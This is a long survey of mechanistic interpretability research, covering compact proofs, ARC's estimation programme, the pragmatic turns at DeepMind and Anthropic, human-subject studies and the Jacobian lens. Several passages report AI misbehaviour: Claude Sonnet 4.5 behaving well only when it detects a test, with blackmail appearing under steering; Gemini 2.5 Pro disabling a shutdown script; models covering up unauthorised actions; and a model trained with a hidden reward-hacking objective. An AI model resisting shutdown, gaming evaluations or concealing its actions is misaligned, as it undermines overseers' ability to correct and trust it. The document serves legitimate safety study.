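Someone who understands a whole network should be able to say how well it performs without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by using an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it, and measuring how short the proof could be. A good explanation should reduce the work needed for the proof, just as an inspector who knows that all the spans of a bridge are identical needs to analyse only one. Yip's team and Wu's team later used this method to grade their accounts of modular addition and S5.

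The network in the main example reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head, no MLP layer and about 8,300 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the team could check them all.

The head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Given 22, 22, 22 and 23, for example, the 23 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 22s share the rest, so the network can still output 23. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the team removed the effect of position on attention, accuracy stayed the same.

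Each proof consists of a program that computes a percentage from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that this percentage can't be higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

A program that always outputs 0% as its lower bound on accuracy gives a very short but useless proof. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy, but is feasible only for tiny tasks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

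Gross's team looked for proofs between these extremes. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so a mixture of wrong candidates can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. The program therefore needs to check only lists that contain the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other. A still shorter proof uses the fact that attention depends on a number's size. It treats all numbers well below the largest alike, assuming that each is as harmful as the worst of them.

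| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simplified lists | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers alike | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and guarantees almost as much. The third takes even less work but loses a quarter of the guarantee, even though the network is just as accurate as before. The loss comes from a step called *pessimal ablation*, which assumes the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage.

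A proof can also combine worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts that both depend on the last number in the list. For one last number the parts are 10 and 0, and for another they are 0 and 10. The lead is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately guarantees a lead of only 0. The team reduced this loss by regrouping the terms so that most of what depends on the last number stays together. Without the regrouping, the 70.2% in the table drops to 34.9%.

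These guarantees can be used to grade an explanation. Some of the shorter proofs assume that the attention scores follow a single pattern based on size. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was generally higher for networks closer to this pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly describes compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it.

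Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained. The proof that runs every input leaves about a billion, one for each possible answer to each input. The 2-million-operation proof leaves about 8,000, but the network has only about 8,300 weights, so by this measure the explanation is hardly more compact than the network itself.

### Why the guarantees don't scale

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. When Gross's team simplified the product of these matrices to its main pattern, the error was small. But when they simplified each matrix first and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

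The real errors don't build up like this, but the team had no short argument for why, so they couldn't use this fact in the proof. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 if the signs are unknown. This problem is worse in deep networks. If the worst-case limit grew by only 10% at each layer, it would be over 9,000 times as large after 96 layers.

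Gross and colleagues call this *compounding structureless errors* and suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors stay small. They also found no way to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. They concede that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the networks, which were already easy to understand.

Language models pose a further difficulty because a proof needs a formal definition of success. "Outputs the largest number" is one, but nobody has written a definition of "never helps a criminal" that a program could check.

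### Estimating instead of proving

As one remedy, Gross's team suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has made such estimates the core of its own programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) is a personal account of the plan, which is to estimate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low.

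Researchers usually estimate how often a model does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. According to the Center's *matching sampling principle*, for any type of network and any degree of precision, some method that works from the weights does at least as well as sampling on average over networks with random weights, though it may do worse on some of them.

A single neuron is enough to show what such a method looks like. Suppose it computes ReLU(3*x* + 4*y*), where *x* and *y* are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve. To find its average activation by sampling, a researcher would need about 21,000 inputs to get a typical error of 1%. But the sum 3*x* + 4*y* also follows a bell curve, with a spread of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and a standard formula then gives the average exactly:

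average activation = 5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

The advantage is greater for rare events. The neuron's activation exceeds 25 when the sum is more than five times its spread, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. About three in four samples of a million inputs would contain no such case, so a researcher who relied on one of these samples might conclude that the activation never gets that high. A researcher can calculate the right frequency from the weights without any examples. The Center hopes to do the same for catastrophic behaviour that never appears in testing.

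A second layer is much harder, because its inputs are the outputs of ReLU neurons, which don't follow a bell curve and aren't independent. An estimator can track each neuron's average and how the neurons vary together, but these don't fully describe the outputs. Even so, Winer reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights more efficiently than sampling does.

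This kind of explanation doesn't have to be human-readable. For a layer of 512 neurons, a table of how each pair varies together has over 130,000 distinct entries, and an estimator can use all of them without anyone knowing what any neuron represents. In the Center's plan, other tools would detect structure as training adds it to the model and pass it to the estimator as advice. The end product is a number that the training process can use.

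Winer admits to having no clear definition of "mechanistic", but the Center's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. Low error on 100 random inputs therefore doesn't count as evidence of low error in general. The rule also covers parts of a model, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs doesn't count as evidence that they correlate on other inputs. This is far stricter than normal practice in the field, where the evidence for a circuit usually comes from a sample of prompts. The Center is this strict because a deceptive model might behave well on every input its developers try.

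The programme still has large gaps. Because a trained network isn't random, the estimator needs the advice about structure, but Winer lists the tools for supplying it as still to be developed. Real inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, don't follow a bell curve. The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores how good an outcome is, which raises the same problem of definition as a proof does.

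### Tiny networks that nobody can explain

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks that it had been studying. The set contains recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, all trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest network that the Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. The modular-addition transformer has more than 200,000 weights, but Nanda's team could explain it because most of them repeat one scheme, with a few frequencies shared among hundreds of neurons. A network with a few hundred weights may have no such scheme and instead depend on many particular compromises, each of which needs its own explanation.

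The two cases also involve different standards. The post mentions the work on modular addition and other groups, but says the field is still not close to fully understanding the AlgZoo models, in the post's sense. Few people minded that Nanda's cosines left 5% of the variation in the logits unexplained, but the Center wants that remainder explained too.

*AlgZoo* argues that ambitious researchers have put too little effort into "fully understanding slightly complex models" and too much into "partially understanding incredibly complex models". It adds that fully understanding models with a few hundred weights should probably become easy before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

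That is hard to dispute if full understanding is the goal, but useful understanding may not have to come in the same order. Doctors learned to treat many diseases long before anyone could explain everything in a single cell.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) describes another obstacle to a full account. Turner, Wu and Batson, of Anthropic, want to read a network like a computer program, with one description that holds in every context. They trained a one-layer transformer and calculated how strongly each feature affects every other through the residual stream.

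Superposition creates some of these connections by accident, because features with overlapping directions are connected even if they never occur in the same text. Turner and colleagues call a connection an *interference weight* if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A large interference weight is hard to distinguish from part of the mechanism by reading the weights alone. So the description depends on the inputs the model receives as well as on its weights.

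### DeepMind's turn to pragmatic work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and six co-authors write that they were "disappointed by the amount of progress made by ambitious mech interp work", both their own and others', and that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach".

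They give several technical reasons. One is superposition, especially when it spreads features across layers. Another is that dictionaries of features have an approximation error that "shows no signs of going away". A third is that when researchers ablate one part of a model, other parts compensate and confuse the result. Finally, an attribution graph explains a single prediction, but models now write long chains of reasoning, use tools and hold multi-turn conversations, so a behaviour may depend on thousands of predictions, with some randomness in each.

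None of this shows that the old aim is impossible. The team "can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work" with time and investment, and they call ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several". Their claim is about where the next researcher would do the most good. Cammarata, writing ten months later, thinks the outlook for the field may be far better than he had feared, so experienced researchers interpret the same evidence differently.

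The team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in situations it classified as tests.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a *steering vector*. They recorded the model's activations on one prompt that implied a test and one that implied a real user, and took the difference, a direction that roughly represents "I am being tested". When they subtracted it from the activations while the model retook the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

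The method needs one subtraction and no explanation of how the model recognises a test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that the field's ambitious work contributed essentially nothing to this result. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed partly to find cleaner directions for concepts, did no better than the simple vector.

The 8% does not measure how Sonnet behaves with real users. The vector only partly removed the model's awareness of the test. It might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubt this but list it as a possibility that researchers must check. They also report that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning the test without leading it to blackmail, one of the behaviours tested. Someone who had tried only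 those vectors might have concluded that the 0% was genuine. The example shows that researchers could not safely rely on the original result, but a better understanding of the mechanism would help them decide which vector's result to trust.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. They read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always allowed it.

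### Judging research by results

To avoid fooling themselves, the team recommend choosing a *proxy task* for each project, which is a test on today's models that should track progress towards a larger goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model. They would also judge ambitious methods by what people can do with them.

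They reached this view partly through their own work on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of 2024 they reduced the reconstruction error without learning what the autoencoders were useful for. They learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful prompts, and now value autoencoders mainly for suggesting things nobody had thought to look for.

Critics reply that such tests can discourage work aimed at understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that work on a model's internals involves extra overhead, yet reviewers compare it with simpler methods that don't. The projects that survive are then those that beat the simpler methods, "not whatever produced understanding". A commenter on the DeepMind post asks how Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be useful for.

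The DeepMind team accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree about how much of it the field needs. But they expect too many researchers to choose it because it is the most enjoyable. They also note that a proxy task can test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't help with a theory that needs ten years of work before it can pass any test. The team say they want their own work to pay off within about ten years.

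### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand models fully by "decomposing them into interpretable components". The team now concentrates on work that could affect safety "either immediately or in the medium term (6 to 18 months)". It has also begun to describe models at other levels of abstraction.

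One of Lindsey's reasons is that "Interpretability is needed for present-day safety work". Anthropic wants to explain misbehaviour, catch it in training and in use, and predict how training will shape later models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. When Anthropic investigates such an incident, the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

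Another reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may stop working. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, researchers may become "less able to catch problems" by reading a model's reasoning, and will have to inspect its activations instead. This also weakens the lesson of the Gemini shutdown case, where the written reasoning happened to reveal the cause.

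These reasons differ from those of DeepMind's team, who were disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved. Lindsey argues here that urgent work has arrived which interpretability researchers are well placed to do. Moving researchers to urgent work doesn't imply that their earlier research was hopeless. Less than four months earlier, Anthropic had published the study by Turner and colleagues, which still pursues the program-like description.

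### Is a complete explanation too big for anyone to understand?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of effort have produced little insight into how AI models behave. They think the effort rests on a mistaken assumption, because a system this complex may have no mechanism simple enough for a person to understand. They recommend working from the top down by studying how broad patterns of activation represent concepts and then controlling those patterns.

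The size of modern models is a reason to doubt that a book-length explanation could be complete. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, about three million times the text of a 300-page book. If most of that content matters and can't be compressed, no book-length explanation will cover it. The DeepMind team similarly describe a network as having some legible structure that drives the main behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They think the field's successes have come from the legible part.

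But an explanation can leave out most of a model and still answer a particular question. A person who wants to know why Claude declines to discuss an invented athlete doesn't need a list of the real athletes it can describe. The objection also has little force against the Alignment Research Center's estimates, because they aren't meant to be read. It applies most directly to the hope that people will read and understand an entire large model.

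The steering vector that worked on Sonnet 4.5 also gives the top-down approach some support. It is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, since it controls a concept through a direction in the activations, without reference to the circuit behind it. But they judge the field's record more harshly than Smith's team at DeepMind, who credit interpretability with discovering that models plan ahead and that they represent whether they recognise a name. Some of these discoveries came from studying features. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also thinks the number of successes is "rising fast", while outsiders' responses range from scepticism to dismissal.

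### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Nanda argues for partial understanding because finding a problem is much easier than ruling one out. In his talk he criticises the field's attachment to plans such as reverse-engineering a whole model "so we can say for sure there's no deception there". He would rather investigate a model that has already done something suspicious, such as putting a security hole in important monitoring code. Researchers then have one event to explain and can look for evidence that the model was confused or that it meant harm.

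Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance a model has a hidden harmful goal, and that a method would find such a goal 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds a goal, the model certainly has one, but if it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls only to about 2%. To lower that chance to one in ten thousand, the method would have to find more than 99.9% of such goals.

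Real methods do raise false alarms. If this one also flagged 5% of harmless models, only 64% of its alarms would be correct. But researchers can test an alarm, for instance by changing the suspicious activations and watching what the model does. When a search finds nothing, they have no specific claim to test.

This asymmetry is a good reason to use partial methods for investigations, but a weaker reason to be satisfied with them, because developers who release a model rely on it having no serious hidden problem. Nanda proposes combining methods. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, in his notes to a 2025 interview with Nanda, describes the hope of detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, this would miss a concept 19% of the time on average. A second method with the same miss rate would reduce that to under 4%, but only if the two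 methods failed independently. If both rely on the model stating its plans clearly, they may miss the same cases.

Very rare failures are the strongest argument for continuing the ambitious work. A fault that appears once in a million conversations would occur a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion a day. A test of a million conversations would miss it more than a third of the time. A partial explanation may not cover it either, since researchers choose which behaviours to explain and tend to choose ones they have seen.

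An estimate from the weights could in principle reveal such a fault before it happened. The Center is far from having such an estimate for a language model. Its best results include the estimator for MLPs with random weights, and in June 2026 Winer still described extending it to transformers as a project the Center could hand to an academic.

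## What must a person know to do this work or read its results?

Extending the Alignment Research Center's estimator to transformers will require advanced probability theory, but most work on a network's internals takes far less mathematics. Nanda advises newcomers to become fluent in linear algebra, which he considers by far the most valuable mathematics for this research. He also recommends basic probability, information theory, optimisation and calculus, and thinks other areas are generally not worth learning except for fun.

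He means more by linear algebra than multiplying matrices. A newcomer should understand how to describe the same vector in different coordinates, how a low-rank matrix differs from a full-rank one, and how to split a matrix into an ordered list of simple patterns. The first two ideas are enough to follow much of the evidence on modular addition, where researchers rewrote the logits as waves and found that the output table had a rank of about 10.

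### Learning to produce an explanation

Nanda recommends that newcomers build a small transformer from scratch in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. They should then learn to program four techniques on a model like GPT-2 Small: patching, training probes, applying a ready-made sparse autoencoder, and collecting the texts that most strongly activate a given part of the model. ARENA, a set of coding tutorials by Callum McDougall, covers much of the same material.

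A real experiment can involve very little mathematics. In one exercise Nanda suggests, the student makes a steering vector for happiness from the average activations on 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. Adding the vector to the residual stream should make the model's answers more cheerful, and the student can ask another AI model to rate how cheerful they are. A careful student would also try a random vector of the same length, to check whether any disturbance of that size changes the ratings.

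Probes are just as simple. Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that they are a "really boring technique" that works. In an earlier guide, Nanda and Smith wrote that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required".

Nanda allows at most a month for the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, followed by sprints of one or two weeks. This schedule is for starting research, and getting good at it takes longer. He sorts the skills by how soon people find out whether they got something right. They can tell within hours whether they fixed a bug, but may need months to learn whether they chose a good problem. He counts spotting results that don't support the researcher's claims among the slower skills, so a beginner may be able to produce a result well before they can tell whether to believe it.

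His advice on mathematics also reflects the research he favours. He no longer recommends studying toy networks trained on algorithmic tasks, including the kind he studied himself. That work needed some of the most specialised mathematics.

Large models add engineering problems. If each activation vector had 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, storing the 40 billion vectors used to train the GPT-4 sparse autoencoder would take 800 terabytes, so engineers have to plan how to generate, store and move the data. Nanda tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power, such as training cross-layer transcoders. Beginners need to know how to use a sparse autoencoder, but not how to train one.

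### Which projects need special mathematics

A project usually needs more mathematics when the network's task has a mathematical structure of its own, or when the researcher wants a proof or a theory instead of an experiment.

| Kind of project | Mathematics beyond linear algebra and basic probability |
|---|---|
| Probes, patching, steering vectors, labelling features, circuit tracing | Some calculus for the gradient-based methods |
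| Modular addition, or how language models represent numbers and counts | Fourier analysis, some geometry |
| Networks that combine shuffles or elements of other groups | Group theory and representation theory |
| Proving a minimum accuracy from the weights | Inequalities and worst-case bounds |
| Estimating behaviour from the weights without sampling | Advanced probability theory |
| Developing singular learning theory | Algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics |

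Researchers can often learn the specialised mathematics once a finding gives them a reason to, as with the stripes in the modular-addition network or the features that showed where Haiku counts characters.

Using a theory can also take less knowledge than developing it. Singular learning theory relies on algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, but researchers can estimate a local learning coefficient by running a sampling program. Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampling method moved the weights too far. Noticing this required care with numerical methods but no knowledge of algebraic geometry. Specialised mathematics also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, since the teams that disagreed about S5 all knew representation theory.

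### What untrained people can see

Much of the field's output is pictures and short texts that anyone can look at without training. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how much people understand from such pictures. They recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image-recognition models. In most of these models, a unit is a neuron that the network applies at every position in the image.

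Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then saw two new images and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. When the examples were photographs, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. They did worse with synthetic images, which a program generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

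None of the models in the study was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old, and the newest designs were harder. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Even ConvNeXt-B is tiny beside a modern language model, so the study can't show what happens at billions of weights.

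The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units. In the main experiment, the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. When the team repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People who could recognise what activated a unit most strongly often couldn't predict how it would respond to other images.

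Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a further problem with the test. They replaced the most strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range. These should have been almost no help to participants, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the model ViT-B/32. Participants could apparently rule out the wrong image using the examples that activated the unit weakly. If those all show corn, for instance, a new picture of corn is probably not the answer.

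Baselines matter when comparing models. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 (83% against 80%), but ViT-B/32 exceeded its own baseline by more than 26 points, compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Colin's team designed new tasks with no wrong image to rule out. Participants studied images that activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active in each one. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Two of these had learned from labelled images, and the other four were general-purpose "foundation" models.

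People's confidence that they understand a feature is weak evidence that they do. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, participants' clicks scored 86 for the larger of the two label-trained models and between 71 and 80 for the four foundation models. Participants felt most confident describing the features of DINOv2, but its click score was the lowest of all the models, and they agreed least about what its features represented.

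Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's capability doesn't predict how interpretable it is, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlation between click scores and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was −0.48. With so few models, this could easily be chance, but it might also reflect a real decline. Using ImageNet images may also favour models that learned from labels. Models whose features were confined to small parts of an image had higher click scores, and this correlation was much stronger, at 0.91.

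Studies like these are expensive. Zimmermann's team calculated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes computed measures of how clear a unit's examples look, and reports correlations above 0.74 with human judgments. Such measures could make it cheaper to screen a whole model, but they would still need to be checked against people's performance.

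### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The participants in those studies looked at ordinary photographs. When a model is better than people at a task, the concepts it has learned may make sense only to an expert. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether four chess grandmasters could learn new concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. All four had held world championship titles.

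AlphaZero compares many possible continuations of a game and selects some over others. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that explained these choices, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. They usually required the selected continuation to score at least as high along the direction, at every step, as the rejected ones. Among the directions that met this condition, they favoured those with few non-zero entries.

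They then trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for each candidate to see whether it could learn the concept, and this stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They removed 27.1% of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games didn't describe them consistently better than activations from human games. About 17 of every thousand candidates would survive both stages.

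Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. All four improved. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This weakened the black king's position enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Someone who doesn't play chess could see that AlphaZero had taken an extra move to reach the same square, but not why the extra move helped.

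The evidence is limited. With only four participants, differences in puzzle difficulty could have affected the results. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, as the researchers acknowledge. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to test this.

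The researchers needed linear algebra to find the concepts, but the grandmasters could learn from them without it. Schut and colleagues also admit that it may be unclear exactly what the example puzzles for a concept have in common. A person can therefore learn from a model's internal representations even when nobody can fully explain what they learned.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Auditors need a different mix of skills because they usually don't know what they are looking for. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for users. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

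The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also questioned the model in unusual ways and searched its training data. The experiment is good evidence that access helps, but weaker evidence for interpretability tools in particular, because those three teams could also read the training data.

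Auditors in this position have to form suspicions and investigate them, and remember that a sparse autoencoder may leave out what they are looking for.

### Why a readable result can be wrong

Checking results takes less mathematics and more suspicion than many people expect. Nanda tells newcomers to treat every result as false until they have shown otherwise, and to be most doubtful of the exciting ones. He also advises them to spend five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be wrong before testing it. If an AI model wrote most of the code for an important experiment, he recommends rewriting that code by hand to catch mistakes.

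A neuron's apparent meaning can change with the text a researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in an early Google language model. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

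The team examined 25 neurons across four collections of text and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns for each neuron. Someone who had looked at only one collection would have found a convincing but misleading label. The team also tried random directions in the space of activations, which seemed just as meaningful. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sentence sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% for randomly chosen sentences.

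Part of the cause is geometric. BERT represents similar sentences by nearby vectors, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the space. The sentences farthest in any direction within a region are likely to be close together, so they tend to have something in common. Similarly, most of the northernmost towns in Italy are German-speaking and most of those in Spain are Galician-speaking, but "north" doesn't mean either language.

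Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the 768 entries of the output vector of BERT's last layer. These aren't neurons in an MLP layer, so the study doesn't show that MLP neurons are equally misleading. But anyone labelling MLP neurons can also check, as the study did, whether a label still fits on a different kind of text.

A label can pass that check without describing anything the network has learned, a problem Méloux's team compared to the dead salmon. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to versions of the Pythia language models with random weights. They had an AI model describe each feature, then tested whether the description could be used to identify the words that activated it. In many cases, descriptions of features from random networks scored about as well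 as those from trained networks. The gap was larger in the smallest models than in the larger ones, which had up to 6.9 billion weights.

This can happen because a random network still represents each word consistently. If it gives "river" the same arbitrary vector every time the word appears, a sparse autoencoder can learn a feature for it, and the label "river" will correctly predict when the feature is active. Heap's team also removed this consistency by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the descriptions then did little better than chance.

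Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract concepts should. Features in random networks usually responded to only one token or a few. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports similar results. Autoencoders from a trained model did much better than those from a random one on most tests that used labelled concepts, but only slightly better on automatic descriptions.

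### Reading the Jacobian lens

A result that looks simple can require a lot of knowledge to read. One example comes from the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026. For any layer and position in a text, it produces a ranked list of words that the activation there tends to make the model output. When the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", the model's answer contained only the count, but the lists included "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lists sometimes included "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test.

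Anyone can read these words, and using the lens takes little preparation. *Jacobian Lens*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers ready-made lenses for several models, and people can explore them on the website Neuronpedia. Judging what the words mean takes more knowledge.

An older tool, the *logit lens*, takes the residual stream from a middle layer and converts it into word scores as if it came from the last layer. As *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains, this assumes that the two layers represent information in the same coordinates. The J-lens first translates the middle layer's vector with a matrix, **J**:

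word scores = output table × normalise(**J** × activation)

To find **J**, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to each number in the middle layer's vector would change each number in the final layer's vectors, at the same position and every later one. A table of these rates of change is called a *Jacobian*. They average the Jacobians over text positions and 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer.

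The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model output from how the model uses it in one particular context, but it can also hide effects that cancel out. If an activation raises the score of "yes" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average effect is zero. The lens then won't connect the activation with "yes", even though it changes the score in every context.

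The lens also treats the rest of the network as linear. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(*h* − 3), where *h* is the strength of an activation. Its rate of change is 0 when *h* is below 3 and 1 when *h* is above 3. If the prompts are evenly split between the two cases, the average is 0.5, and multiplying *h* by this average gives the wrong answer in both:

| Strength *h* | Actual output | Estimate from the average |
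|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The basic lens can show only words that are single tokens, so it may miss an idea that needs a phrase. In roughly the first third of the model, its lists are noisy and mostly make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also report that most of the model's features lie outside the part of the activations that the lens describes, so the model may be using an idea even when the word for it doesn't appear. Because the lens ranks the whole vocabulary, some word always comes first, and a reader needs to know which words usually appear before treating one as a discovery.

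Still, there is good evidence that the words can reflect something the model uses. When Gurnee's team removed the representations linked to recognising that it was being tested, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it otherwise concealed. Their main findings also held when they changed details of the method, such as the number of prompts they averaged over. But the lens may not work equally well on every model, and the GPT-2 post reports a failed replication.

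Even a reliable list of the model's ideas doesn't show how the model arrived at them. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes tools that find a model's variables, such as the J-lens, from tools that find its algorithms. The word "halfway" on the list may show that the model is tracking its progress, but not how it does so. Researchers need something like an attribution graph to learn that.

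In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that the average can be misleading because some positions in the text give very noisy rates of change. If nine positions give 0.5 and a tenth gives −40, the average is −3.55, which is not close to any of the ten values.

Their improved version, the *J++ lens*, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines these using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor lists. It also calculates the Jacobians differently and filters out words that appear spuriously. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

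The lens still uses one matrix per layer, so effects that cancel or aren't linear can make its output misleading. The filtering also needs checking, because removing odd words makes the list easier to read but not necessarily more faithful to the model. Someone using the lens to decide what to investigate next can tolerate such errors, but a researcher who wants to report that a model was planning to deceive its users should change the relevant activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

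### Knowledge and errors by task

| Task | Knowledge needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Run a standard experiment on a small model | Linear algebra, basic probability, programming | Leaving out a control, such as a random vector |
| Explain a network that does modular addition or combines shuffles | The same, plus Fourier analysis or representation theory | Treating a good mathematical fit as proof of the algorithm |
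| Train a feature dictionary on a large model | The same basics, plus large-scale data and computing skills | Judging the dictionary only by its reconstruction error |
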